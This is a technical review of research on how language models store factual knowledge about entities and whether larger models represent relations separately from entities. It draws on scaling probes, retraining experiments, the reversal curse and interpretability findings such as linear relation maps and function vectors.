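Li (2026) gives the most developed version of the argument in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which separates procedural skill, such as reasoning or following instructions, from factual knowledge. Better training methods can fit the same skill into fewer parameters. But a model can't derive the start date of a particular student hacking contest from general principles, so it has to store the date.

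Storing a founding year from a range of about 500 years takes roughly nine bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Li uses an estimate from earlier research that transformers can store between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million founding years, and only if it stored nothing else, not even grammar.

To test the argument, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and gave them to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as we would expect if facts take up room even when the model is not using them.

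More surprisingly, Li found that factual accuracy at a fixed model size rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers have estimated that the model size needed for a given level of general capability halves about every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

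One of Li's filters weakens the result about size. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, judging that such questions were probably ambiguous. This makes accuracy more likely to rise with capability, regardless of what the models know. The filter does not easily explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

### Memorization and scale

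Verbatim memorization, in which a model reproduces a training passage word for word, also increases with scale. Li cites studies by Carlini and colleagues from 2021 and 2023 for this. Li also cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, which found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a looser test, which requires the right fact but not the original wording. They gave models the text leading up to each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, usually about 100 words, and had them either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If a model usually got either task right, they counted the fact as *encoded*, or stored in the model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had apparently failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters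 to 23% at 27 billion. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

The passage may sometimes have helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The high figures also depend on using Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent things. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify their field and name a piece of their work.

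### Common facts and rare ones

Models learn many facts from texts that mention two entities together. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that accuracy on a question correlates strongly with how often the relevant entities appear together in the pretraining text. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

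To study what larger models use their extra capacity for, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained a small and a medium-sized version of four architectures on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that named both entities. The table gives accuracy for the small version, then the medium one.

| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences | Facts with 1,024 or more |
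|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| LLaMA | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

All four architectures improved on the rarer facts in the larger models, while two improved and two got worse on the common ones. The gains are small, but so are the differences in model size. The results suggest that a small model already stores the most famous facts and a larger one adds less famous ones, which is the opposite of what displacement would predict about storage.

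### Removing documents and retraining

A correlation between co-occurrence and learning doesn't show that co-occurrence causes learning, because famous entities also appear separately in many texts. Kandpal and colleagues had tested for causation by removing 30% of the pretraining data and training a new model from scratch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for it with less compute, using two OLMo 2 models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) whose developers have published the training data and intermediate versions. They identified facts that a model first got right at the end of a short stretch of training, went back to the version from before that stretch, changed some of the documents and repeated the training.

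One experiment replaced every document in the stretch of training data that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, which amounted to between 0.5% and 4.7% of documents. The models learned the facts less well, but their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Another experiment replaced every document that mentioned either entity, between 17.3% and 43.7% of the total, and the models did not learn the facts at all. Their accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the models does not explain this failure.

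The models needed recent text about Paris or France to learn that Paris is the capital of France. They could still learn plenty about capitals in general from documents that mentioned neither, but this was not enough. It is less clear whether models can learn the fact from documents that mention only one of the two, because they had already trained on earlier documents, some of which would have mentioned both. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that a model might connect the two entities through a chain of other facts.

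Knowledge of general science, like knowledge of names, depends on particular documents. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions, some of which concern abstract concepts and no particular entity. When they replaced the documents that a keyword search had matched to questions from SciQ, a science benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, against a baseline of 25%.

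### Training without names

These experiments removed whole documents, so they also removed whatever those documents taught about relations. To test whether a model can learn relations without entities, researchers would need to hide the names and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Knowledgeless Language Models*.

The researchers used software to find names in the pretraining text and replace them with placeholders such as "Person74". The software covered people, organizations, places, products, events, laws, languages, creative works, nationalities, and religious and political groups. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so a model could follow a person through an article without building up knowledge about that person across articles. The researchers left numbers, dates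 and pronouns unchanged. The software missed 10% to 13% of the names.

For each design, they trained one model on the original text and another on the anonymized text, with the same settings and amount of data. They then fine-tuned both on each task, again hiding names from the second model. The table shows scores for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Task | Original text | Anonymized text |
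|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts with no passage to read (LAMA) | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| Answering LAMA questions from a passage | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| Everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Anonymized training almost eliminated factual recall but improved reading and common sense. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 65.8 after anonymized training and 64.4 after ordinary training, although anonymized training made it worse at telling apart different senses of a word.

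Cohen and colleagues list the same average recall, 2.9%, whether they hid the names in the test questions or left them in. This suggests that recall collapsed because the knowledge was missing, and not only because the names were hidden. Hiding the names would lower recall on its own, since no model can name the capital of an unidentified country.

These are the best available results on whether models can learn relations without learning about entities, and it seems they largely can. But the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The placeholders also showed whether something was a person, a place or a company. And common-sense questions test general knowledge more than specific relations such as "broke a promise to".

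The study supports displacement less than it seems to, because Cohen and colleagues forced their models to do without entities and did not show that models come to do so by themselves as they grow. In the study's ordinary models, recall without a passage to read instead rose with size, from 12.5% at 135 million parameters to 34.7% at 1.7 billion, given the same 2.5 billion tokens of training.

The training losses also provide less support for the rival view than they appear to. In the pair trained on 10 billion tokens, the final loss was 0.82 on the original text and 2.14 on the anonymized text. Names make many continuations easier to predict, as Cohen and colleagues point out. But the two models were predicting different text, and arbitrary placeholders are hard to predict, so the gap overstates how much knowledge of entities helps.

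### The reversal curse

Models often can't use a fact in both directions, which they should be able to do if they learned it as a relation between two entities. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the models the description, the right name was no more likely to follow than a random one. Researchers call this failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A" the *reversal curse*. Grosse and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to word order using influence functions, but the reversal curse appears in the models' answers.

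Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment and added multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters. Scores for open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. Scores for multiple-choice questions are accuracies, and guessing would score 25%.

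| Order in the training sentences | Open question: name to description | Open question: description to name | Multiple choice: name to description | Multiple choice: description to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Description first | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |

After training on sentences with the name first, the model almost never produced the name when given the description, but it could often pick the name from a list. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that it had learned the connection but failed to recall it. Familiarity with the pairing alone doesn't explain why the model could pick the right name. Sentences with the description first paired names and descriptions just as closely, yet the model did barely better than chance on multiple-choice questions about them.

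Their explanation is that names trigger recall. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact about a real celebrity before answering, the fact began with the person's name more than 90% of the time, even when the question gave only a description and the names were in the answer options. A model that has learned to get from a description to a name, but not the reverse, therefore starts with the name and has trouble recalling the description. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model showed the same pattern, so the problem does not quickly disappear with size.

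This is some of the clearest evidence that models organize knowledge by entity. It also suggests a reply to the claim that models store the connection in both directions. A model given four names to choose from can retrieve what it learned about each, using only the direction it was trained on, so success on multiple choice doesn't show that it stored the reverse.

### Storage or recall

Calderon and colleagues attribute the difficulty with reversed questions to recall, based on tests with real facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about facts it had stored when they followed the direction of the source text, and 74% when they were reversed. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, none of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions, though the reply about going through the options applies here too.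 The training text probably contained many of these real facts in both orders, so this is a milder test than one with invented celebrities.

Large models may know more about obscure entities than they can directly recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

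A controlled experiment shows that a model can store facts yet be completely unable to recall them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on invented countries and their capitals. One copy was trained only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions. Both copies then learned a new set of facts in the same way, as statements.

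Both copies completed the new statements more than 99% of the time. The researchers then tried a form that neither copy had seen, a list entry reading "- Capital of X:". The copy that had seen only statements never answered correctly, while the other did 97.7% of the time. Since both had learned the new facts through identical training, the difference must come from how they had earlier learned to retrieve facts.

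This retrieval skill is quite abstract. When the earlier training used facts about currencies instead of capitals, the model still answered 90% of the capital questions in list form. It reached 63.9% even when every capital in the earlier training was wrong. But the copy trained on five forms scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is". Jang and colleagues show that a model can fail to answer a question about a fact it has learned well, but they do not settle the dispute over the reversal curse, because they varied the wording and not the direction.

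The dispute may be partly about whether to count a fact as stored when a model can recall it only from the name. Either way, recall depends on which entity comes first, and it would not if the relation were fully abstract.

### Facts with no matching sentence

Those who emphasize abstraction can reply that models also answer questions about facts they have apparently never read. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to their eight models' answers, giving the probability that a model answers correctly when x sentences in the training text name both entities:

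F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

The fit gave zero for L₀, a constant rate of error, and 0.88 for x₀. The exponent α is larger for models that learn more from each sentence. It was 0.103 and 0.120 for the two LLaMA models, so with 100 matching sentences the curve gives the smaller model about a 45% chance of answering correctly and the larger one about 49%. With no matching sentences, it gives every model a chance of 1 − 0.88, or 12%. Questions in this test had about 32 possible answers on average, so blind guessing would succeed roughly 3% of the time.

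A model might do better than blind guessing by inferring from related facts. If it has read that a politician attended school in Lyon and served in the French parliament, it can make a good guess at her nationality. It might also favor common answers, which takes little abstraction. Or the count might be too low, because the matching method misses facts whose two names appear in separate sentences. Christoph and colleagues mention both educated guesses and crude matching, and the curve is consistent with either. A similar doubt applies to the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered model still answered correctly.

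The curve also forces every model to have the same value at zero, so it cannot show whether larger models are better at working out facts they have never read, as the abstraction claim would predict. Even if they are, the politician example suggests that working out such facts requires more knowledge of entities, since the guess depends on knowing where she went to school.

### Do they compete for capacity?

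A model can't use the same parameter to store a founding year and to do something else, so at some point abstraction and knowledge of entities must compete for parameters. The results from anonymized training look like evidence that they already do, since models that stored almost nothing about entities got better at common sense.

But in the SmolLM family, the average gain on three common-sense tests was 3.9 points at 135 million parameters and 5.2 points at 1.7 billion. If freed capacity were the reason for these gains, the smallest models should have gained most, because they have the least capacity to spare. Cohen and colleagues also continued training an ordinary model on anonymized text. Its common-sense score rose from 55.6 to 58.9, more than half of the gain from full anonymized training, while its factual recall fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. Some of that improvement may come from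 the additional training. Still, the model improved at common sense while keeping most of its knowledge of entities, so the gains more likely come from anonymized text teaching models to rely more on context.

Li's comparison over time supports the same conclusion. Among models of a given size, scores on obscure facts did not fall. They should have fallen if large improvements in reasoning had crowded out facts. The comparison relies on other researchers' estimates of how much reasoning improved, but it covers 100 models, far more than any of the retraining studies.

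Both kinds of knowledge also grow together as models get larger. When the ordinary SmolLM models were scaled from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text, factual recall nearly tripled and accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. Abstract skills can also make knowledge of entities more useful. For example, Jang and colleagues' model used what it had learned about currencies to retrieve capitals.

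So the evidence is against the idea that more capable models replace stored knowledge of entities with abstract relations, at least at the sizes tested so far. It is less informative about what knowledge models use. The ordinary models scored lower at checking claims against evidence, which suggests that stored knowledge can interfere even when the relevant facts are in the text they are given. But those models were small, and larger ones might be better at ignoring what they have stored.

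## Whether networks represent relations separately from entities

Large models can answer many questions about France, and they can also apply relations such as "is the capital of" to countries in general. A network could do both without representing relations separately from entities, by learning that "capital", "France" and "Paris" tend to go together and learning a similar association for every other country. Or it could have one component for France, used for every question about France, and another for "is the capital of", used for every country. Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a talk on work with Jack Merullo, Qinan Yu and Carsten Eickhoff, presents these as two possible mechanisms. The model may predict the next word from word associations, or it may infer a function and apply it to the country.

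The abstraction claim holds only if networks use something like the second mechanism. Displacement also requires the component for France to matter less as models grow, which can be tested only by comparing models of different sizes.

### From France to Paris

A model's output step turns the vector in its last layer into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers to see which words are most probable partway through. Pavlick and her collaborators did this for questions like "What is the capital of France?" In most of the models they examined, the country's name first became the most probable word. A multilayer perceptron layer then added an update to the vector, and the capital replaced the country.

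To test whether the update contained the relation or just the city, the researchers took it from a question about Poland and added it while the model read a nonsense string, "table mug free China". An update that contained only "Warsaw" should have pushed the model towards Warsaw, but the model moved towards Beijing. Across world capitals, the right city's average rank rose from about tenth to third, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. So the update applied the relation to other countries, though usually too weakly to produce the answer.

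The steps came at similar points in models of very different depths, which gives no evidence that the mechanism grows with model size. The pattern was missing for some relations, such as a person's nationality, in which several inputs share an answer.

The update can't be the full explanation, because the model must also store the fact that the capital of France is Paris. Work by Geva and colleagues (2023) suggests how the model retrieves such facts. According to the summary in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), multilayer perceptron layers first add many of the entity's attributes to the vector at its name. This step depends mostly on the name and much less on the words before it. Information about the relation then reaches the position where the model will answer, and attention heads extract the attribute that matches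 the relation.

On this account, the vector at "France" comes to hold information about Paris, the French language, the euro and much else, regardless of the question. The relation then selects which of this information is used. Chughtai and colleagues later found that several independent mechanisms contribute to recall, and that their contributions are added together at the output. This may be why one research team found a perceptron layer that turns a country into its capital, while another found attention heads that fetch the capital from the country's name.

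### A relation as a linear map

Let s be the vector at "France" in an intermediate layer, after the network has gathered its facts there, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model reads off "Paris". Between them is a long nonlinear computation, F. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a much simpler formula could stand in for it:

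o = F(s) ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation but not on the country. To estimate them, the researchers took a country s₀ and measured how much each number in the output would change with each number in s₀. These slopes make up W. A straight-line approximation around s₀ is then

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

which gives b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. They averaged W and b over eight examples. The slopes came out too shallow, so they also multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 in the case of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

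A line fitted to F in one place works elsewhere only if F is nearly straight. For example, if F(s) = s², the slope at s = 3 is 6, so the line fitted there is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. So if a map estimated from eight countries also works for France, the network is probably treating countries in much the same way, as we would expect if it had a reusable "capital of" component.

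Hernandez and colleagues measured a map's *faithfulness* by how often it gave the same first token as the full model. In GPT-J, the map for the prompt "The capital of … is" was 84% faithful, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The map for the sport an athlete plays was about 80% faithful, and the one for a person's occupation was between 41% and 46% faithful. The researchers tested 47 relations and, for 48% of them, found a map that worked for most subjects.

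They also checked that the model uses the part of the vector that the map reads. Working backwards from the formula, they calculated how Miles Davis's vector would have to change for the answer to "Miles Davis plays the" to become "guitar" instead of "trumpet":

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o′ is the output vector for someone who does play the guitar. For capitals, such edits changed the model's answer as intended 94% of the time.

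One exception is the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried was more than 6% faithful for that relation. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the network to encode them linearly in one layer. The model therefore answers questions about a country's capital and a company's head in different ways, even though the questions have the same grammatical form.

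Hernandez and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Because the three models come from different developers, this shows that linear maps exist at several model sizes but doesn't show that larger models use them more.

### How much of the map comes from the entity

Rohweder and colleagues argue that differences between entities mostly explain why "capital of" looks like a linear relation and "chief executive of" does not. They put each entity into a neutral sentence, such as "France is known for", and adapted a method by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) to estimate which words the entity's internal vector would lead the model to output. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to a question about a particular relation.

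When Rohweder and colleagues calculated rankings without mentioning any relation, the answer typically came about 7th among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary for capitals and about 32,000th for chief executives. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, these rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. The map for capitals therefore works well largely because the model already ranks Paris highly when given only the name "France".

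A correlation can't show that the maps rely on what the neutral sentence reveals, and the rankings predicted poorly when there were very few or very many possible answers. For example, first names are not "known for" having a gender, but a map can still do well because it only has to choose between two options. The scoring also creates some false successes because it counts only the first token. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model got credit for answering "University" for 54 of them. Some apparent failures of a relation were failures to identify the entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the method returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

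Rohweder and colleagues repeated the analysis on six more models. Across all seven, which had 6 to 27 billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. The largest model was in the middle, at 0.55.

Their most direct test of separation swapped parts between maps. The formula has a term that depends on the entity, Ws, and a constant, b. The researchers chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and estimated one map for "capital" and another for "largest city". They then combined the constant from one map with the entity term from the other. If the constant carries the relation, the "capital" constant combined with the "largest city" entity term should still give Canberra for Australia, not Sydney. They did the same for 24 athletes, with maps for sport and position. The table gives the number of correct answers.

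| Constant taken from | Original entity term | Entity term from the other relation | Entity term from "is known for" | No entity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position played (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport played (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Exchanging the entity terms made little difference except for largest cities, so the constant seems to encode most of the relation. But without an entity term, the constant never produced a correct city. These results roughly match the simplified equation φ(x) = φᵣ + φₑ, in which one term encodes the relation and the other the entity. They also refine the earlier view that each relation has a separate matrix. Hernandez and colleagues had found that a constant without any matrix did poorly, but related relations now appear able to share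 much of the same matrix.

The separation is far from complete. The full model answered correctly for all 22 countries, while the original maps were right for only 12. When the maps failed, they sometimes gave a famous city connected with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland or Paris for Morocco. They also did better on countries that appear more often in text. The capital map was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset but only five of the 13 rarer ones that Rohweder and colleagues added. Relation maps therefore seem to work best for entities the model has learned well, which is not what we would expect if they freed the model from its dependence on particular entities.

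Stereotypes can take the same form as facts. Seven of Hernandez and colleagues' relations concerned implicit biases, such as the religion that a model associates with a person's name. In OLMo-3-7B, the map from names to religions was 97% faithful, though a high score was easier to reach because there were only about five religions to choose from. Even so, a general relation, "has the religion", draws out a bias attached to a particular name. A model that handles relations better could therefore become better at expressing such biases.

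### Function vectors

The linear maps start from an entity and describe what a relation does to it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the relation itself. They gave a model prompts of example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and recorded the average output of each attention head at the point where the model had to answer. They then shuffled the answers so that the pairs no longer followed any rule, which made the model much less likely to answer correctly.

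Next, they restored the average output of one head at a time and measured how much this helped:

effect of a head = P(correct answer with the head restored) − P(correct answer without it)

The *function vector* for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the most helpful heads. In GPT-J, this sum includes ten heads, mostly in the early-middle layers. Adding the function vector for capitals about a third of the way through the network should make the model answer "Paris" when given just the word "France".

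Adding the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without any examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time by itself and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector. These figures cover only words for which the model could already give the right answer when it had ten examples, so the vectors were triggering an ability the model already had.

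A function vector is better evidence for a separate relation than a linear map, because researchers can move it from one input to another. The vector for capitals is an average over many countries and does not single out Paris, so when the input is France, the answer has to come from the model's representation of France. Todd and colleagues found that the output words a vector most promotes were not enough to reconstruct its effect, which suggests that the vector does more than push the model towards the names of capital cities.

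Todd and colleagues tested models from 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 2 70B, did best, with 83.8% accuracy, but this may not mean that abstraction grows with scale. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored 57.1%, no better than GPT-J with 6 billion. Those two models come from the same organization and were trained on similar amounts of text, between 400 and 500 billion tokens. Llama 2 70B comes from a different organization and was trained on two trillion tokens, and the researchers built its function vectors from 100 heads instead of ten. Any of these differences could explain its higher score.

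### The same relation in another language

If a model has one abstract representation of "opposite", it should use that representation in French as well as English, and in multiple-choice questions as well as lists of word pairs. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors do not meet this standard. For the same relation, function vectors extracted from open-ended prompts and those extracted from multiple-choice prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

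The researchers then searched for heads that were less sensitive to format. They gave each model 1,050 prompts covering seven relations in three formats and compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations, regardless of format. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

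To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote English prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French, and added a vector for "antonym" to make the model favor antonyms. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most after the word "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, with the increases in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
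|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | French word fragments "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French opposites, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice question. The concept vector pushed the model towards "sweet" every time. The model therefore contains a representation of "opposite" that carries over between languages.

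But the network's answers don't depend mainly on that representation. In every model tested, the 20 best concept-vector heads and the 20 best function-vector heads had at most four in common. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. When the researchers looked for heads whose effect on the answer carried over from one format to another, they found the function-vector heads again. So a network can represent a relation abstractly while relying mostly on a version tied to the question's format. Earlier studies that treated function vectors as purely abstract relations overstated what they had found.

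Opiełka and colleagues compared sizes within families, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Concept vectors mixed in less of the prompt's format than function vectors in all four models. But function vectors mixed language with relation more in the larger models, where they substantially raised the probability of French translations. This effect was negligible in the smaller models. We would not expect this result if surface features mattered steadily less as models grew. It doesn't show that larger models are less abstract in general, though, because their vectors may simply have had stronger effects of every kind. The best evidence that sharing between languages grows with size is still Grosse and colleagues' work on translated queries, which measured influence rather than internal representations.

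All seven relations in the study link ordinary words, such as "hot" and "cold" or "cat" and "cats". The study therefore doesn't show whether relations between people or companies have equally stable representations, and displacement depends on whether they do.

### Turning names into variables

Some rules do not depend on what the words mean. Anyone who notices the pattern in "Kenya lamp Kenya, Peru chair Peru, France door" will continue with "France", and would do so just as easily with invented names. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B infers abstract rules and identified three stages.

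In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* convert tokens into variables according to how they relate to other tokens. In the example, "France" would become A and "door" would become B. In the intermediate layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the next variable in the sequence, which is A after A B. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* look up what A stands for and predict "France".

This is the clearest case of a network handling a relation without regard to the entities in it. The network must still keep the entities' identities somewhere, because the last stage needs "France" and could not finish the sentence from "A" alone. Qin and colleagues' family puzzles gave a similar result.

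*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three similar heads in the first layer of a model that the researchers trained themselves. Moving these heads' outputs between prompts that followed different rules had the effect they expected from heads that encode a variable rather than a particular token. This makes it less likely that symbolic heads are peculiar to Llama3-70B. Neither finding shows that such heads become more common or more influential with scale. Qin and colleagues' threshold of roughly ten billion parameters is more relevant to that question, though it concerns success at a task rather than the number of heads.

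### Why training might favour separation

A model can need far fewer numbers if it represents entities and relations separately. Suppose a text might be about any of 200 countries and any of 20 relations, and the model is unsure which. Tracking a probability for every combination takes 3,999 numbers (200 × 20, minus one because the probabilities add up to 1). If the country and the relation are independent, the model can track them separately with 199 + 19 = 218 numbers and lose no information.

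In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn this kind of compact representation during training. They generated artificial sequences from five hidden processes, merging the five outputs at each step into a single token. The data did not explicitly indicate that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the model's activations fell to about ten.

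The models separated the processes even when this made their predictions worse. When the processes were not independent, the models still represented them separately at first and added dimensions only later in training. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to divide the world into parts. Their main models had only four layers. Versions with vectors four times as wide gave similar results, so the tendency did not depend on a shortage of dimensions.

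Countries and relations in real text are much messier than five artificial processes. Even if the result carries over, it supports the claim that models learn abstract relations, but not that these relations replace specific entities, because the representation of the country keeps its own dimensions.

Besides separating entities from relations, a model has to record which entity plays which part. Adding two companies' vectors together loses track of who sued whom, but Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple way to preserve it. If x is the company that sues and y the company it sues, the network can multiply each by a different matrix before adding them:

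r = Ax + By

Reversing the roles now gives Ay + Bx, which is generally a different vector. But every company now has two codes, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features and leave open how common they are in real networks. If they are common, counting entity and relation features would be a poor way to compare a small model with a large one, since a network that handles more roles would seem to contain more features for the same company.

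### When the name changes how the model reads the evidence

Most of the experiments so far require a model to give a fact about an entity, so its answer almost has to depend on the entity. A better test of displacement is whether a name changes how the model treats other information.

Ferrando and colleagues found that a language model's activations at a name differ between familiar and unfamiliar entities, and that this difference helps determine whether the model answers a question or declines to. The model's response can therefore depend on the entity even when the relation is the same. The finding does not show whether the influence of this difference rises or falls with model size.

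A 2026 case study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used the name of Mary Mallon, a cook in the United States known as "Typhoid Mary", who carried typhoid without symptoms. The experimenter described a fictional outbreak and asked the model whether there was enough information to justify public health action. The descriptions varied the disease and the suspect's name, job, symptoms and laboratory result. For comparison, the experimenter used 33 common names and three near misses, such as "Mary Mallan".

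The results are easiest to follow in log-odds. If p is the probability of a "yes", the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and in the simplest model of bias a name just adds a constant:

log-odds with the name = log-odds without it + c

A constant c would mean that Mallon's name shifted the model's log-odds by a fixed amount and left the effect of the evidence unchanged. The common names had little or no effect, but "Mary Mallon" raised the log-odds by an amount that depended on the evidence. The increase was largest when the laboratory result was positive and smallest, sometimes close to zero, when it was negative. For typhoid, it was also larger for a cook without symptoms than for one with them. This is the opposite of what epidemiology would suggest, but it matches the history of Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms.

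The experimenter traced the effect to the last fragment of the name, "on", the only part that distinguishes "Mallon" from "Mallan". Replacing that fragment's vector in the first few layers removed the effect entirely. By layer 26, the effect was entirely in the vector from which the model produces its answer. This fits the account in which the network gathers stored information about a name at its last fragment and then passes it on, although here the model had not been asked about Mallon's history.

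The name may even have changed how the model interpreted the question. When asked separately what "public health actions" meant in the typhoid scenario, the model put isolating the cook first whenever she was called Mary Mallon, even after a negative test. With the other names, it put isolation first only after a positive test.

The case counts against a clean separation of entities from relations, because the combined effect of the name and the evidence was not the sum of their separate effects. However, Llama still responded sensibly to laboratory results when the suspect was Mallon. Mallon is also an extreme choice, with a rare name and a single famous story that closely matches the scenario. Early trials with two other models of similar size suggested a similar effect, but the study did not test whether it is weaker in a much larger model.

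### Stored facts against the text

A model can also represent a fact about an entity without stating it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, covering many different facts, the true answer was the model's first choice only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the linear map for the relation to the vector at the entity's name, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. GPT-J's output followed the prompt, but London could still be decoded from its representation of England. From the output alone, we might have concluded that the model had not stored facts about England or had stopped using them.

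Pavlick and her collaborators found that models use different mechanisms to recall an answer from memory and to copy it from the prompt. The perceptron layers that turn a country into its capital are necessary for recall but play no role in copying. After "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", the two mechanisms compete, with copying favouring London and recall favouring Warsaw.

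In Pythia, a family of open models, larger models gave the memorized answer more often and the answer in the text less often. This change appeared first for the countries mentioned most often in the training data, then spread to rarer ones as the models grew. Within this family, then, knowledge attached to a country's name influenced the output more in larger models, which is the opposite of what displacement predicts.

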